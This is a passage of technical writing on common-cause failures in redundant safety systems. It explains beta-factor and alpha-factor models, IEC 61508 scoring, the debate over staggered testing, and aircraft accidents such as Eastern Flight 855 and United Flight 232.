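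If each cooling train fails on one demand in a hundred, and a tenth of those failures are shared, then Q is 0.01 and β is 0.1. The independent part of Q is 0.009 and the shared part is 0.001. Two trains fail together with probability 0.009² + 0.001, or about 0.00108. Three fail together with probability 0.009³ + 0.001, or about 0.0010007.

| Trains, of which one is enough | Independent | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
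|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.000198 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.000101 | 0.0010007 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00010001 | 0.00100001 |

If the trains were independent, the third and fourth would each cut the risk a hundredfold. With β at 0.1, the third cuts it by 7% and the fourth by less than a tenth of one percent. An analyst who assumes independence therefore underestimates the risk by a factor of 11 for two trains, 1,000 for three and 100,000 for four.

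The probability that both of two trains fail is almost the same as the 0.00109 given by a correlation of 0.1, because β and the correlation are nearly equal when failures are rare. For larger groups, correlations between pairs don't determine the probability that all the trains fail. Fleming's model assumes that a shared cause always disables every train in the group.

### The floor under redundancy

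Adding trains cannot reduce the system's failure probability below the shared part, βQ. A single train fails with probability Q, so redundancy can reduce the failure probability by a factor of at most 1/β, which is ten when β is 0.1.

Kenexis, a consultancy, says in *Continuing in definitions…* that with a β of only 1%, a second device helps greatly, a third helps very little, and a fourth is essentially useless. That is right for reliable devices. If each fails once in a thousand demands, the third lowers the system's failure probability by about 9%. But if each fails once in a hundred, as in the table, the third halves it. A third device is worth having, roughly, only if β is no larger than Q.

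For most designs, weakening the coupling is therefore a better investment than adding another copy. Suppose the owner of two trains with β at 0.1 can afford one improvement. Adding a third identical train would reduce the failure probability from 0.00108 to 0.00100, while halving β to 0.05 would reduce it to 0.0095² + 0.0005, or 0.00059.

Designers have several ways to lower β. Separation puts the trains where one fire or flood cannot reach them all. Diversity uses different designs or methods for the same job, so that a defect in one train need not exist in another. Staggered maintenance keeps a crew from repeating a mistake on every train in one shift. A common rule is to finish work on one channel and successfully run its diagnostic tests before starting the next. At Three Mile Island, such a check might have caught the closed feedwater valves.

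None of these measures is certain to work. Analysts normally treat fully diverse components as immune to common-cause failure, but *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, warns about diverse components that contain identical parts. For example, two pumps from different makers may use the same model of relay.

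### Estimating β from failure records

Where operators have kept good records, they can estimate β by counting. Suppose plants with paired pumps report 36 pumps that failed alone and two cases where both pumps in a pair failed from one cause. That makes 40 pump failures, 4 of them shared, so β is 4/40, or 10%. One more double failure would raise the estimate to 14%, and one fewer would lower it to 5%. Because shared failures are rare, β stays uncertain even when there are plenty of single failures to count.

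The counting also involves judgement. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. In one case, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. This looked like a typical common-cause failure until investigators found that one hydraulic unit powered all the valves, and that a crew had recently overhauled it, probably leaving air in the lines. Ideally, an analyst should model a shared component like this as a separate source of failure.

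Hauge and his co-workers counted failures as common-cause only if they came to light in the same test or at about the same time in operation. But a root cause that nobody finds and removes after one failure can disable a second component after the next test. Many notifications did not describe the cause, so the reviewers asked operating staff or inferred a shared cause when a series of similar components failed in the same way.

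### Estimating β from a checklist

Many industries have too few records to estimate β even by a rough count. Analysts then judge it from a system's defences against shared causes. Govardhan Rao and colleagues, in their 2023 review, trace this approach to 1987. In one early method, an expert chose the value directly, setting it lower for better defences. In another, experts assessed 19 factors, assigned partial beta factors and multiplied them. This raises the same question of independence as multiplying probabilities, since one defence may work less well where another is missing.

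The checklist most engineers now encounter is in an annex to Part 6 of IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. The 2010 edition (IEC, 2010) is still in force, and its method covers only hardware. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) describes the 37 questions, in eight groups, that an assessor answers.

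| Group | Typical matter for the assessor |
|---|---|
| Separation | Whether the channels have separate cables, circuit boards and cabinets |
| Diversity and redundancy | Whether the channels use different technologies or design teams |
| Complexity, design, application, maturity and experience | Whether the system is simple and its techniques have a successful record |
| Assessment, analysis and feedback | Whether designers study past failures and remove shared causes |
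| Procedures and human interface | Whether written instructions are detailed and maintenance is staggered |
| Competence, training and safety culture | Whether designers and maintainers understand common-cause failure |
| Environmental control | Whether heat, corrosion and vibration stay within the specified range |
| Environmental testing | Whether tests show that the equipment can withstand such conditions |

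Each answer is worth points, and the total determines β. For a pair of channels, the 2010 tables give values from 0.5% to 5% for logic units, which decide when to act, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for "final elements" such as valves. A pair of logic units can therefore be credited with at most a 200-fold improvement over a single unit, and a badly defended pair of valves with at most a tenfold improvement.

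The assessor works out two values, β for dangerous failures that automatic diagnostics miss and β_D for those they detect. If λ_DU and λ_DD are the rates of undetected and detected dangerous failures, the rate of common-cause failures is

λ_CC = λ_DU × β + λ_DD × β_D

A shared cause may not make every channel fail at the same moment. If heat is slowly damaging two circuit boards and a self-test catches the first failure, operators may be able to cool the cabinet or shut down the process before the second board fails.

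The points themselves are harder to justify. *Appendix 10. Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, in the handbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, contains a related checklist. In the first of its two columns of scores, an assessor can award up to 85 points if programmable channels are on separate circuit boards, 90 if they are in separate racks and 95 if they are in separate rooms or buildings. Separate boards may provide most of the protection against a fault confined to one board, but nearly all the protection against a fire like the one at Browns Ferry would come from moving the channels from separate racks to separate rooms or buildings, which adds five points.

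### What the assessor is really asked

The assessor uses all the scores to estimate how many of a component's next hundred failures would also disable its partner. A β of 2% means the assessor expects about two.

An assessor can't see that number by inspecting a cabinet, but can see whether the cables run separately, so the checklist replaces one very hard question with 37 easier ones. Somebody still had to decide how many shared failures are prevented by running cables separately. In their 2024 proposal, Govardhan Rao and colleagues criticise the standard for giving no basis for its scores, which also leaves engineers with no consistent way to add questions about newer technology.

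Their proposal adds 33 questions and adopts another scoring method. The assessor first caps β at 10% if the organisation's safety culture is strong, 20% if it is moderate and 30% if it is poor. The answers then determine what fraction of the cap applies. This makes more of the judgement visible but doesn't remove it, because the caps also come from judgement and experience. An assessor's opinion of the safety culture alone can triple the result.

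The Norwegian review provides some evidence of how accurate such judgements are. The petroleum industry had previously based its values of β mostly on expert opinion and figures from nuclear plants. Hauge and colleagues proposed new values two to four times as high. Where the shared term dominates, redundant systems would then fail two to four times as often as their designers had calculated.

The IAEA recommends a more cautious use of a judged value. The analyst first assigns every redundant group a "presumably conservative" β of 0.1, solves the fault trees, and then studies in detail only the groups that matter to the result. A rough value is good enough for this screening, provided it isn't too low. A β of 0.1 would have been too low for the Norwegian equipment, for which all the new values were above 10%, although the agency was writing for nuclear plants.

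Voting on a third edition of Part 6 of the standard closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition adds ways to estimate β for redundant circuits on one board and for complex semiconductors, where two channels may be a fraction of a millimetre apart.

### Groups larger than two

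Fleming assumed that a shared cause disables the whole group. This is harmless for a pair of trains, because any cause they share disables both. With three or more trains, some shared causes will disable only two. For example, a technician might miscalibrate two instruments before a colleague notices.

If one working train is enough, the assumption makes the system look less reliable than it is. The 2023 review notes that the original model suits pairs but, for more redundant systems, predicts lower reliability than operators observe. Engineers often accept this as an error on the safe side.

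Fleming's model can also underestimate the probability of system failure. In a system that needs two of its three trains to work, again with Q at 0.01 and β at 0.1, each train suffers a shared failure with probability 0.001. The model assumes that every shared failure disables all three trains, so it gives a probability of 0.001 that the system fails from shared causes. But suppose shared causes only ever disable two trains. Each train belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so each pair must fail with probability 0.0005 for the train's total to be 0.001. Losing any of the three pairs fails the system, so the probability of system failure from shared causes is 0.0015, and the model's figure is too low by a third.

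The IAEA warns that leaving out partial failures leads analysts to underestimate the frequency of accidents. The effect on the estimated core damage frequency is usually small, but it depends on how many trains the system needs, and the agency wants analysts who model only the loss of the whole group to check that this simplification is reasonable. The models in the next section assign partial failures their own probabilities.

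A related complaint is that the model uses the same β for groups of two and groups of four. Adding a fourth control rod produced a hundredfold improvement under the square-root method in WASH-1400, but produces almost none under Fleming's model. The real improvement is presumably somewhere in between, since a flood that stops two pumps in a room will probably stop four, but a bad batch of bearings may have gone into only some of them.

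The usual remedy is to multiply β by a factor that depends on the size of the group and how many of its components must work. The Norwegian method does this, and the draft of the new standard from IEC (2025) includes a table for it. If the factor for three trains were one half, for example, the floor in the worked example would fall from 0.001 to 0.0005. The method stays simple, but somebody must estimate another number.

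*Quantitative Aspects of Common Cause Failures and Review of Commonly Applied Models* (Schedl, Floetzer and Wind, 2014) judges the single-parameter model the most effective for typical uses in air traffic management, based on a supplier's experience with a large European project. Two benchmark exercises in the 1980s, one European and one Scandinavian, found that the choice of model hardly mattered as long as analysts used consistent data. If so, an analyst with spare time would usually do better to examine the failure records than to refine the formula.

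### When β rises and the plant gets safer

Because β is a ratio, it can change even when the number of shared failures stays the same. Suppose a plant's pumps fail 100 times in 10,000 demands, with 90 independent failures and 10 shared ones. Q is 0.01 and β is 10%. If the plant eliminates half of the independent failures, the total falls to 55, Q falls to 0.0055, and β rises to 18%. The probability that both pumps in a pair fail drops from 0.00108 to 0.00102. The plant is slightly safer, but a manager who watched only β would think it had become much less safe.

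An analyst who copies the old β of 10% from a handbook and combines it with the new Q makes a more dangerous mistake. He gets a shared probability of 0.00055, when the true figure is still 0.001, because he has counted a reduction in shared failures that never happened. He can avoid this by estimating β and Q from the same equipment over the same period, or by reporting the shared probability βQ, which limits the redundant system's reliability.

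In the Norwegian data, fire dampers had the highest β of any equipment group, at 20%, against 12% for shutdown valves. But the valves failed much more often, so the reviewers counted about six failures that belonged to common-cause events per hundred valves, compared with about five per hundred dampers.

### A number without a cause

The most practical complaint about β is that engineers can't use it to work out what to fix. A value of 10% may come from damp, a bad procedure or a design flaw, and the calculation is the same in each case. β is also little help in deciding how worried to be about a particular failure. If one of two pumps has just stopped because of a worn bearing, the chance that the other is also affected depends far more on the bearing's history than on an average over all past causes.

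Checklists partly answer this complaint, because a low score indicates a missing defence. Hauge and colleagues wrote separate checklists for each type of equipment for this reason, covering design, environment, and operation and maintenance. They describe defences such as sand filters, which remove a root cause by preventing erosion, and putting pressure transmitters on different pipe segments, which weakens the coupling.

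A more thorough approach is to remove a known cause from β and model it as a separate event in the fault tree. IAEA advises this wherever possible and cites a later risk assessment of Surry, one of the two plants in WASH-1400. The analysts found that steam could collect in all three trains of the auxiliary feedwater system and stop the pumps from moving water. Two pumps had electric motors and one had a steam turbine, but this difference gave no protection against steam in the pumps. The analysts added a separate event for this failure, and then had to make sure they did not count it again in their general allowance for common causes.

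Engineers are also trying to make the general allowance account for the causes of failures. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines one such attempt, which explicitly includes those causes when estimating how often components fail together.

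## Multi-parameter models and the alpha factor

The beta-factor model cannot represent a shared cause that disables only part of a group. In the 1970s and 1980s engineers built several models that can, which differ mainly in what the analyst has to estimate. Nuclear analysts now mostly use the alpha-factor model, and they estimate its parameters by counting how many components each recorded event disabled.

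### Two out of three

The three-component system that Stott and colleagues analyse, which fails when any two components fail, has seven cut sets once common causes are included. If the components are identical, three probabilities describe them all:

- Q₁, that a particular component fails from a cause of its own
- Q₂, that a shared cause disables a particular pair and spares the third component
- Q₃, that a shared cause disables all three

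Adding up the cut sets gives the system's failure probability:

Q_S = 3Q₁² + 3Q₂ + Q₃

Engineers call this description the basic parameter model. Each component belongs to two of the three pairs, so its own total failure probability is

Q = Q₁ + 2Q₂ + Q₃

Suppose again that Q is 0.01 and that a tenth of each component's failures are shared, so Q₁ is 0.009. The beta-factor model assigns the whole shared part, 0.001, to Q₃. But half of it may come from causes that disable only two components, in which case Q₂ is 0.00025 and Q₃ is 0.0005.

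| What the system needs | All shared failures disable three | Half of the shared part is in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three components | 0.00124 | 0.00149 |
| One of three components | 0.00100 | 0.00051 |

If the second column is right, the beta-factor model underestimates the risk by about 17% for the first system and overestimates it by almost a factor of two for the second. Raising β would correct the first error but make the second worse.

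The bottom row uses a different sum, Q₁³ + 3Q₁Q₂ + Q₃. The middle term covers cases where a shared cause disables two components and the third fails on its own. Boolean algebra also produces combinations in which one shared cause disables A and B while another disables A and C. Stott and colleagues doubt that such combinations are meaningful. One solution is to define the shared events as mutually exclusive, which gives these combinations a probability of zero.

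An analyst could in principle estimate Q₂ directly by dividing the number of times a pair failed by the number of times a pair could have failed. Failure databases contain only the first number, so analysts have to reconstruct the second from plant records and assumptions about testing, which accounts for most of the demands on standby equipment. The later models avoid much of this work by estimating only how failures divide among singles, pairs and larger groups, and taking the total, Q, from other data.

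### Shocks that may or may not disable a component

The binomial failure rate model, which Vesely adapted in 1977 from earlier work by the statisticians Marshall and Olkin, describes how shared failures come about. Components fail independently at a rate λ. From time to time, at a rate μ, a shock hits the whole group, and each component then fails with probability p, regardless of what happens to the others. A shock disables exactly k of m components with probability

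C(m, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(m − k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m.

The silty water in the earlier example with three trains was a shock of this kind, with p at one half.

The model needs only three numbers, λ, μ and p, however large the group is. But the formula then fixes how often shocks disable two components relative to three, four or more. With four components and p at 0.1, a shock disables exactly two of them 486 times as often as it disables all four. That may be realistic for a bad batch of bearings but not for a fire, so later versions add a second, "lethal" shock that always disables every component.

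Shocks are also hard to count. With the same four components, about 66% of shocks disable nothing and leave no record. Another 29% disable one component, which looks like an ordinary independent failure. Only about 5% disable two or more components, which would lead an analyst to suspect a shock. The analyst must estimate both μ and p from those few cases.

### More Greek letters

The Multiple Greek Letter model keeps β and adds further conditional probabilities. β becomes the probability that a component's failure is shared with at least one other component. γ is the probability that it is shared with at least two others, given that it is shared with at least one. A group of four needs another letter, δ. For three components,

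Q₁ = (1 − β)Q

Q₂ = ½ × β(1 − γ)Q

Q₃ = βγQ

The factor of one half is there because a component in a group of three has two possible partners. With β at 0.1 and γ at 0.5, these formulas give the probabilities in the second column of the table above. Setting γ to 1 reduces the model to Fleming's.

β and γ are fractions of component failures, so an event that disables three pumps adds three failures to the count. An analyst who treats those failures as three separate observations counts one piece of evidence three times, which makes the estimate look more certain than it is. The analyst has again wrongly assumed independence, this time between records in the data.

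### Counting events

Ali Mosleh and Nathan Siu proposed the alpha-factor model in 1987, according to O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*. (Stott and colleagues date it to 1985.) It counts events instead of components. If n_k is the number of recorded events that disabled exactly k components in groups of m, then

α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m)

In the invented records from the discussion of β, 36 pumps failed alone and two pairs failed together. That makes 38 events, so α₂ is 2/38, or 5.3%. β is 10%, because 4 of the 40 failed pumps failed in pairs. Both figures are correct, but anyone who compares an alpha factor from one handbook with a beta factor from another will think the first plant is better protected than it is. The gap widens in larger groups. In the three-component example, β is 10%, but α₂ is 2.7% and α₃ is 1.8%.

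Counting events makes it easy to combine scarce data with wider experience. The analyst starts with a prior, an estimate from many kinds of equipment expressed as a number of imaginary events, and adds the real ones. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, does this for emergency diesel generators at American nuclear plants. His prior for pairs is worth about 22.9 events, of which 0.469, or 2.1%, are double failures. The records of generators that failed to start contain 145.4 single failures and one double. On their own they put α₂ at 0.68%, and together with the prior at

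(0.469 + 1) / (22.9 + 146.4) = 0.87%

The prior matters more where double failures are rarer. For generators that started but failed while taking up their load, the records contain about 175 events, including the equivalent of only 0.17 double failures. The estimated share of double failures is therefore 0.10% without the prior and 0.32% with it, so more than two thirds of the final estimate comes from the prior, which reflects experience with other equipment.

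### A sixth of a double failure

Fractional failures come from impact vectors, which analysts use to turn event reports, most of them ambiguous, into counts. An impact vector lists how much weight an event contributes to each possible outcome (no components disabled, one disabled, two disabled, and so on). If one cause plainly disabled both pumps in a pair, all the weight goes to "two".

In one of the events that Degonish uses, from 2008, one of five diesel generators failed while running and the other four were degraded. The analysts gave each degraded generator a 10% chance of counting as failed. If those chances are independent, the event's weight divides like this:

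| Generators disabled | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6561 |
| 2 | 0.2916 |
| 3 | 0.0486 |
| 4 | 0.0036 |
| 5 | 0.0001 |

To use this list for a plant with two generators, the analyst has to estimate what the same cause would have done to a smaller group. For example, in a simpler event from 2013, two of four generators failed. Of the six possible pairs of generators, one contains both that failed, four contain one of them, and one contains neither. For a two-generator plant, the event counts as one sixth of a double failure and two thirds of a single failure. That sixth makes up nearly all of the 0.17 double failures among the generators that failed while taking up their load.

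The event with five generators shrinks to 0.046 of a double failure in the same way. This figure depends on treating the four 10% chances as independent, although whatever degraded one generator presumably degraded the rest. If all four would have failed together or not at all, the event would count as 0.10 of a double failure, more than twice as much. The false assumption of independence that the models are meant to correct is therefore present in their data.

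The analyst also has to account for uncertainty about cause and timing. Suppose two pumps fail two weeks apart, and the analyst is 70% sure that this was one shared event. The analyst then counts 0.7 of a double failure and 0.6 of a single failure, because there is a 30% chance that the pumps failed separately, which would be two single failures.

Converting records from small groups to larger ones is harder, because it is impossible to tell from a report whether a cause that disabled two pumps would also have disabled two more that the plant did not have. For this step, the 1998 guide, NUREG/CR-5485, uses the parameter p from the binomial failure rate model, which the analyst has to judge. O'Connor and Mosleh point out that single failures are ambiguous too. The 2013 event adds two thirds of a failure to the count that the model treats as independent, even though the event had a shared cause.

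### Why the test schedule matters

To calculate a system's failure probability, the analyst has to turn the alpha factors back into Q₁, Q₂ and so on. The guide gives two formulas. The first is for non-staggered testing, in which a crew tests the whole group together:

Q_k = [k / C(m − 1, k − 1)] × (α_k / α_t) × Q

where α_t = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mα_m

α_t is the average number of components that an event disables. Multiplying α_k by k and dividing by α_t converts a fraction of events into a fraction of component failures. C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of different groups of k that include a given component, and dividing by it shares the probability among them.

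The second formula is for staggered testing, in which the crew tests one component at a time at evenly spaced dates:

Q_k = [1 / C(m − 1, k − 1)] × α_k × Q

For the pumps with 36 single failures and two double failures, the first formula gives a probability of losing both pumps of 10% of Q, the same fraction as β. The second gives 5.3% of Q. The two formulas differ by almost a factor of two on the same records, and for larger groups the difference can approach a factor of k.

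This is because staggered tests reveal shared failures sooner. Suppose a crew tests each of two standby pumps every four weeks. If they test both on the same day, a fault that has disabled both can stay hidden for up to four weeks, and for two on average. If they alternate, testing one pump every two weeks, the next test of either pump reveals the fault, so it stays hidden for only one week on average. Staggering therefore halves the average time that a shared cause keeps both pumps out of action. A fault in only one pump stays hidden as long as before, because only that pump's own test reveals it.

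Krcal and Bäckström (2014), in *Time Dependent Analysis with Common Cause Failure Events in RiskSpectrum*, a paper about a commercial risk-analysis program, supply a derivation of the second formula that the guide leaves out. When pump A passes its test, the result rules out every shared failure that includes A. Over a full cycle of staggered tests, a crew therefore checks each group of k components k times, and the expected number of events that disable k components is proportional to

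k × C(m, k) × Q_k

This equals m × C(m − 1, k − 1) × Q_k. Summed over every k, it comes to mQ, because the terms C(m − 1, k − 1) × Q_k add up to one component's total failure probability. Dividing the first expression by that sum gives

α_k = C(m − 1, k − 1) × Q_k / Q

and solving for Q_k gives the formula for staggered tests.

The argument holds only if the crew tests the other pumps as soon as pump A fails its test. American rules require this kind of follow-up for emergency diesel generators within 24 hours. At a plant without such a rule, the second pump could stay broken until its own scheduled test, and the records might then show two single failures.

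The tests must also be spread out as the formula assumes. Krcal and Bäckström describe a system with two trains of two components each, in which the crew tests both components of one train together and both components of the other train later. A fault that has disabled all four components can then be found at only two points in each test cycle, rather than four. Applying the staggered formula for a group of four could therefore make the system look safer than it is.

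In another respect, the formula is conservative. If staggering shortens shared failures, each component's total failure probability, Q, should fall too, but the formula keeps Q fixed and assigns more of it to independent failures and smaller groups. Krcal and Bäckström calculated how much Q should fall for five sets of alpha factors. The reduction was between 3.3% and 6.5% for four sets and 21.7% for the fifth, which had an unusually large share of multiple failures.

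### The dispute over staggered tests

Stott and colleagues, who worked on risk assessments for NASA, found a problem in how the guide estimates α. Under staggered testing, a shared failure of three components has three chances per cycle to be discovered, while an independent failure has one. By the guide's own counting, α should then be

α_k = (n_k / k) / (n₁/1 + n₂/2 + … + n_m/m)

but the guide uses the uncorrected fraction for both kinds of testing. For the 38 pump events, the correction lowers α₂ from 5.3% to 1/37, or 2.7%.

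The corrected and uncorrected fractions give the same result when each is used with the right formula. Putting the corrected 2.7% into the first formula, which multiplies by k, gives a shared probability of 5.3% of Q, and so does putting the uncorrected fraction into the second. An analyst who puts the corrected fraction into the second formula counts the benefit of staggered testing twice and wrongly gets 2.7% of Q. Krcal and Bäckström warn of a similar mistake with software that simulates each test date. The simulation already accounts for the shorter time that shared failures stay hidden, so it should start from the non-staggered formula.

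Analysts on NASA's Constellation programme, which was developing new spacecraft, could not agree on which alpha-factor formula to use, and the programme let each of its parts choose the one that matched its own testing. But the alpha factors they used came from nuclear plants, and the way a crew checks a rocket has no bearing on how those plants found their failures. If a study compared two designs and assumed staggered tests for only one, that assumption would make that design look safer.

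Stott and colleagues therefore recommended the non-staggered formula whatever the actual test schedule. They accepted that staggering might weaken the coupling, for instance if different technicians tested different components. But neither formula describes this benefit, so they wanted analysts to study the coupling factors directly.

Which side is right depends on the fault. The argument about hidden time is sound for faults that develop while equipment stands idle, such as corrosion, but it does not apply to a component that breaks from the strain of starting or to a design flaw that only a real emergency would expose. Failure records often don't separate these cases well enough to choose a formula for each. When they don't, NASA's rule is a reasonable precaution, although it can overstate the probability of losing k components by a factor of up to k.

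Degonish returned to the question with the diesel generators. Plants test them on staggered dates, but the industry's event records do not show whether staggered or non-staggered testing revealed each failure, and the prior combines data from equipment tested both ways. He used four combinations of assumptions to calculate the probability that both generators in a pair fail to start, and published figures ranging from 1.27 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.22 × 10⁻⁵.

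Two of those four figures are half what his formula gives, apparently because the calculation left out the factor k. In those two cases, the independent and shared parts also add up to less than the total failure probability of 2.22 × 10⁻³ that he started from. With the factor restored, the four figures range from 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the assumptions about testing change the result by about a factor of two.

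Degonish compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle has three defensible answers, depending on how the chord is chosen. Similarly, an alpha factor is well defined only if the testing that produced the data is specified.

### Pumps that are not alike

All of these formulas assume that the components are interchangeable, so that any pair is as likely to fail together as any other. O'Connor and Mosleh give an invented example in which this is false. Pumps 1 and 2 share a room and a maintenance team. Pump 3 has a different room and team, but the installers of pumps 1 and 3 followed the same procedure. Counting only the causes that each pair shares, they found that 3.9% of failure events would disable both pumps 1 and 2, while 0.1% would disable both pumps 1 and 3. An ordinary alpha-factor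 model uses the same Q₂ for every pair, so it doesn't account for the benefit of moving pump 3 to a different room.

Like β, the alpha factors stay the same whatever caused a particular failure. The causal methods reviewed by Wishart and colleagues are meant to address this limitation.

### Three pumps and a tank

NUREG/CR-5485 applies the alpha-factor model to an auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies water to a reactor's steam generators when the main supply fails. It has three pumps, and each fails to start on a given demand with probability 0.00165. If the pumps fail independently, the probability that none of them starts is

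0.00165³ = 4.5 × 10⁻⁹

The guide gives α₃ as 0.0479. With the formula for staggered tests, the probability that a shared cause stops all three is

0.0479 × 0.00165 = 7.9 × 10⁻⁵

This is about 17,600 times the independent figure. Even if the estimate of α₃ were ten times too high, the shared cause would still be more than a thousand times as likely as three separate failures. Choosing between a cautious beta factor and a carefully estimated alpha factor makes little difference by comparison. A β of 0.1, which the IAEA recommends for a first screening, would give 1.65 × 10⁻⁴, about twice the guide's result.

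The dispute over testing matters more here than it did for pairs. With the same α₃, the formula for non-staggered tests would give roughly 2 × 10⁻⁴, though the exact figure depends on α₂. That is more than the guide's total of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ for the whole system.

Common-cause events make up over 93% of that total. The three pumps failing to start together account for about two fifths of it, and other shared failures for roughly another half. An analyst who ignored common causes would count only the independent failures, which make up 6.5% of the total in the guide's table, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, and so would underestimate the system's failure probability by a factor of about 15. The guide puts the underestimate at "two orders of magnitude", which is larger than its table implies.

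Most of the remaining 6.5% comes from one tank. The system has no backup tank, so losing this one is a minimal cut set by itself, and its probability isn't multiplied by that of another failure. The guide counts the loss as an independent failure because only one component has failed. But the tank is also a shared supply, which the analyst has drawn explicitly in the fault tree, like the power supply for two pumps.

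The tank probably explains the gap between the two factors. If it accounted for nine tenths of the 6.5%, for example, the other combinations of independent failures would add up to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, and ignoring common causes would make the rest of the system look more than a hundred times safer than it is. "Two orders of magnitude" would then accurately describe the error for the redundant equipment, but not for the whole system.

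A second tank could reduce the system's failure probability by at most 6.5%, while removing whatever can stop all three pumps from starting would reduce it by about 40%.

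## Redundancy in aircraft and spacecraft

Every spare adds weight to an aircraft or rocket, so designers usually stop at two, three or four copies of anything important and depend heavily on those copies not failing together. In three accidents during the 1980s, the copies did fail together, or one failed while the other could not take over. Official investigators recorded how engineers had justified the redundancy in each case and what the copies turned out to share.

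### Three engines without seals

On 5 May 1983, Eastern Air Lines Flight 855 left Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board. The aircraft, a Lockheed L-1011, had three engines with separate oil supplies and could fly safely on two. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984), a warning light showed low oil pressure in the middle engine about twenty minutes after take-off. The captain ordered the flight engineer to shut that engine down and turned back to Miami, where the weather was better. Eight minutes later, all three oil gauges read zero.

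The crew told air traffic control that the chance of all three engines having lost their oil was "almost nil", which the captain later put at "one in millions". They therefore looked for a common cause in the gauges rather than the engines, and asked the airline's technical staff whether one electrical fault could affect all three gauges. Five minutes later the second engine stopped, and five minutes after that the third. The aircraft glided from about 13,000 feet to 4,000 while the cabin crew prepared the passengers for a landing in the sea. On the third attempt the pilots restarted the middle engine, which still worked because they had shut it down early, and they landed at Miami without injuries.

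The night before, two mechanics had replaced the master chip detector in each of the three engines. The detector is a magnetic plug in the oil line that collects metal particles, which warn of wear inside the engine. All three new detectors lacked the two rubber O-rings that keep oil from leaking past the plug.

The coupling factor was the mechanics' shared habit of taking detectors with the rings already fitted from a cabinet in the foreman's office, although their written instructions told them to fit new rings themselves. That night the cabinet was empty, so one of them drew three detectors from the stockroom. The detectors came in sealed packages tagged as serviceable, and both men assumed that the rings were in place. One mechanic worked on the two wing engines and the other on the middle engine. Dividing the job gave no protection because both had made the same assumption. They then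 turned each engine over for about ten seconds to check for leaks, but the airline later found that a leak took about twenty seconds to appear.

Rolls-Royce, which made the engines, calculated that Eastern's had failed in flight about 0.27 times per 1,000 hours in 1982, leaving out problems with chip detectors. Treating the engines as independent, the chance of losing all three in a given hour is

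0.00027³ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹

or one in 50 billion. The captain's "one in millions" was thousands of times more cautious than the product rule, and still far too confident for an aircraft on which someone had just done the same job three times.

Eastern estimated that its mechanics had changed more than 100,000 detectors since October 1981. Before the accident, it had recorded four cases of missing rings in that time, or about one per 25,000 changes. If mechanics forgot the rings independently on each engine, they would forget all three about six times in every 100 trillion times they changed the detectors on all three engines of an aircraft. The accident was the fifth recorded case, and it affected three engines. Five cases are too few for a reliable alpha factor, but they are enough to reject independence.

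There had been twelve incidents of oil loss in twenty months, counting those with damaged rings or detectors that had fallen out. Eastern and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) blamed the individual mechanic each time. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984), a letter to the FAA, criticized the agency for having "treated incidents as unique, disconnected events". The FAA had assumed the incidents were independent, much as the crew had assumed the engines were. Eastern then began packing the rings separately, so that a mechanic had to fit them, and required a leak check of at least thirty seconds.

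### Three hydraulic systems in one tail

The pilots of a DC-10 cannot move its control surfaces without hydraulic power, so the aircraft has three hydraulic systems, each driven by a different engine. Any one of them is enough to fly and land the aircraft. On 19 July 1989, the fan disc of the tail engine on United Airlines Flight 232 burst at cruising altitude, and all three hydraulic systems failed.

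The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) shows that the designers had considered shared causes of failure. The hydraulic systems could transfer power through linked pumps without exchanging fluid, so a leak in one would not drain another. One set of pipes ran down the left side of the fuselage and another down the right. The designers kept one system's pipes away from the wing engines and ended another's short of the area most exposed to fragments from the tail engine. The manufacturer had demonstrated to the FAA that the aircraft met a rule requiring that no single engine failure jeopardise safe flight.

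All three systems still had to reach the tail, because the elevators and rudder are there. This shared location was the coupling factor. The debris spread more widely and hit harder than the designers had allowed for.

Just after the accident, John Gallipault, who directed a private aviation safety institute, told the Los Angeles Times that design engineers expected such a loss "something like once every 300 years" (*Fear of Flying*, 1989). He presumably meant across the whole fleet, since at that rate per aircraft a fleet of several hundred would have one every year or so. A fleet-wide rate of one in 300 years gives about a 6% chance of at least one loss in the eighteen years the DC-10 had been in service. The accident is therefore weak evidence against the engineers' estimate, but much stronger evidence against the rule about single engine failures, which allowed for no such accident.

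Investigators traced the burst to a defect in the metal of the disc, from which a fatigue crack had grown. Inspectors had checked the disc with fluorescent dye six times in seventeen years, most recently 760 flights before the accident, and passed it each time. Repeated inspections by one method are a weak form of redundancy, because a method that misses a flaw once is likely to miss it again, at least until the crack grows.

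The NTSB named inadequate inspection at United's overhaul shop as the probable cause. James Albright, a pilot who writes about accidents, disagrees in *Case Study United Airlines 232*. He accepts that poor maintenance led to the engine failure, but argues that an engine failure should never have disabled all three hydraulic systems, and blames the way the FAA certified aircraft. The NTSB focused on the root cause and Albright on the coupling, although the NTSB's statement of cause also mentions that the debris overcame the protection in the hydraulic design. The difference in emphasis matters because better inspection would make burst discs rarer but no less dangerous.

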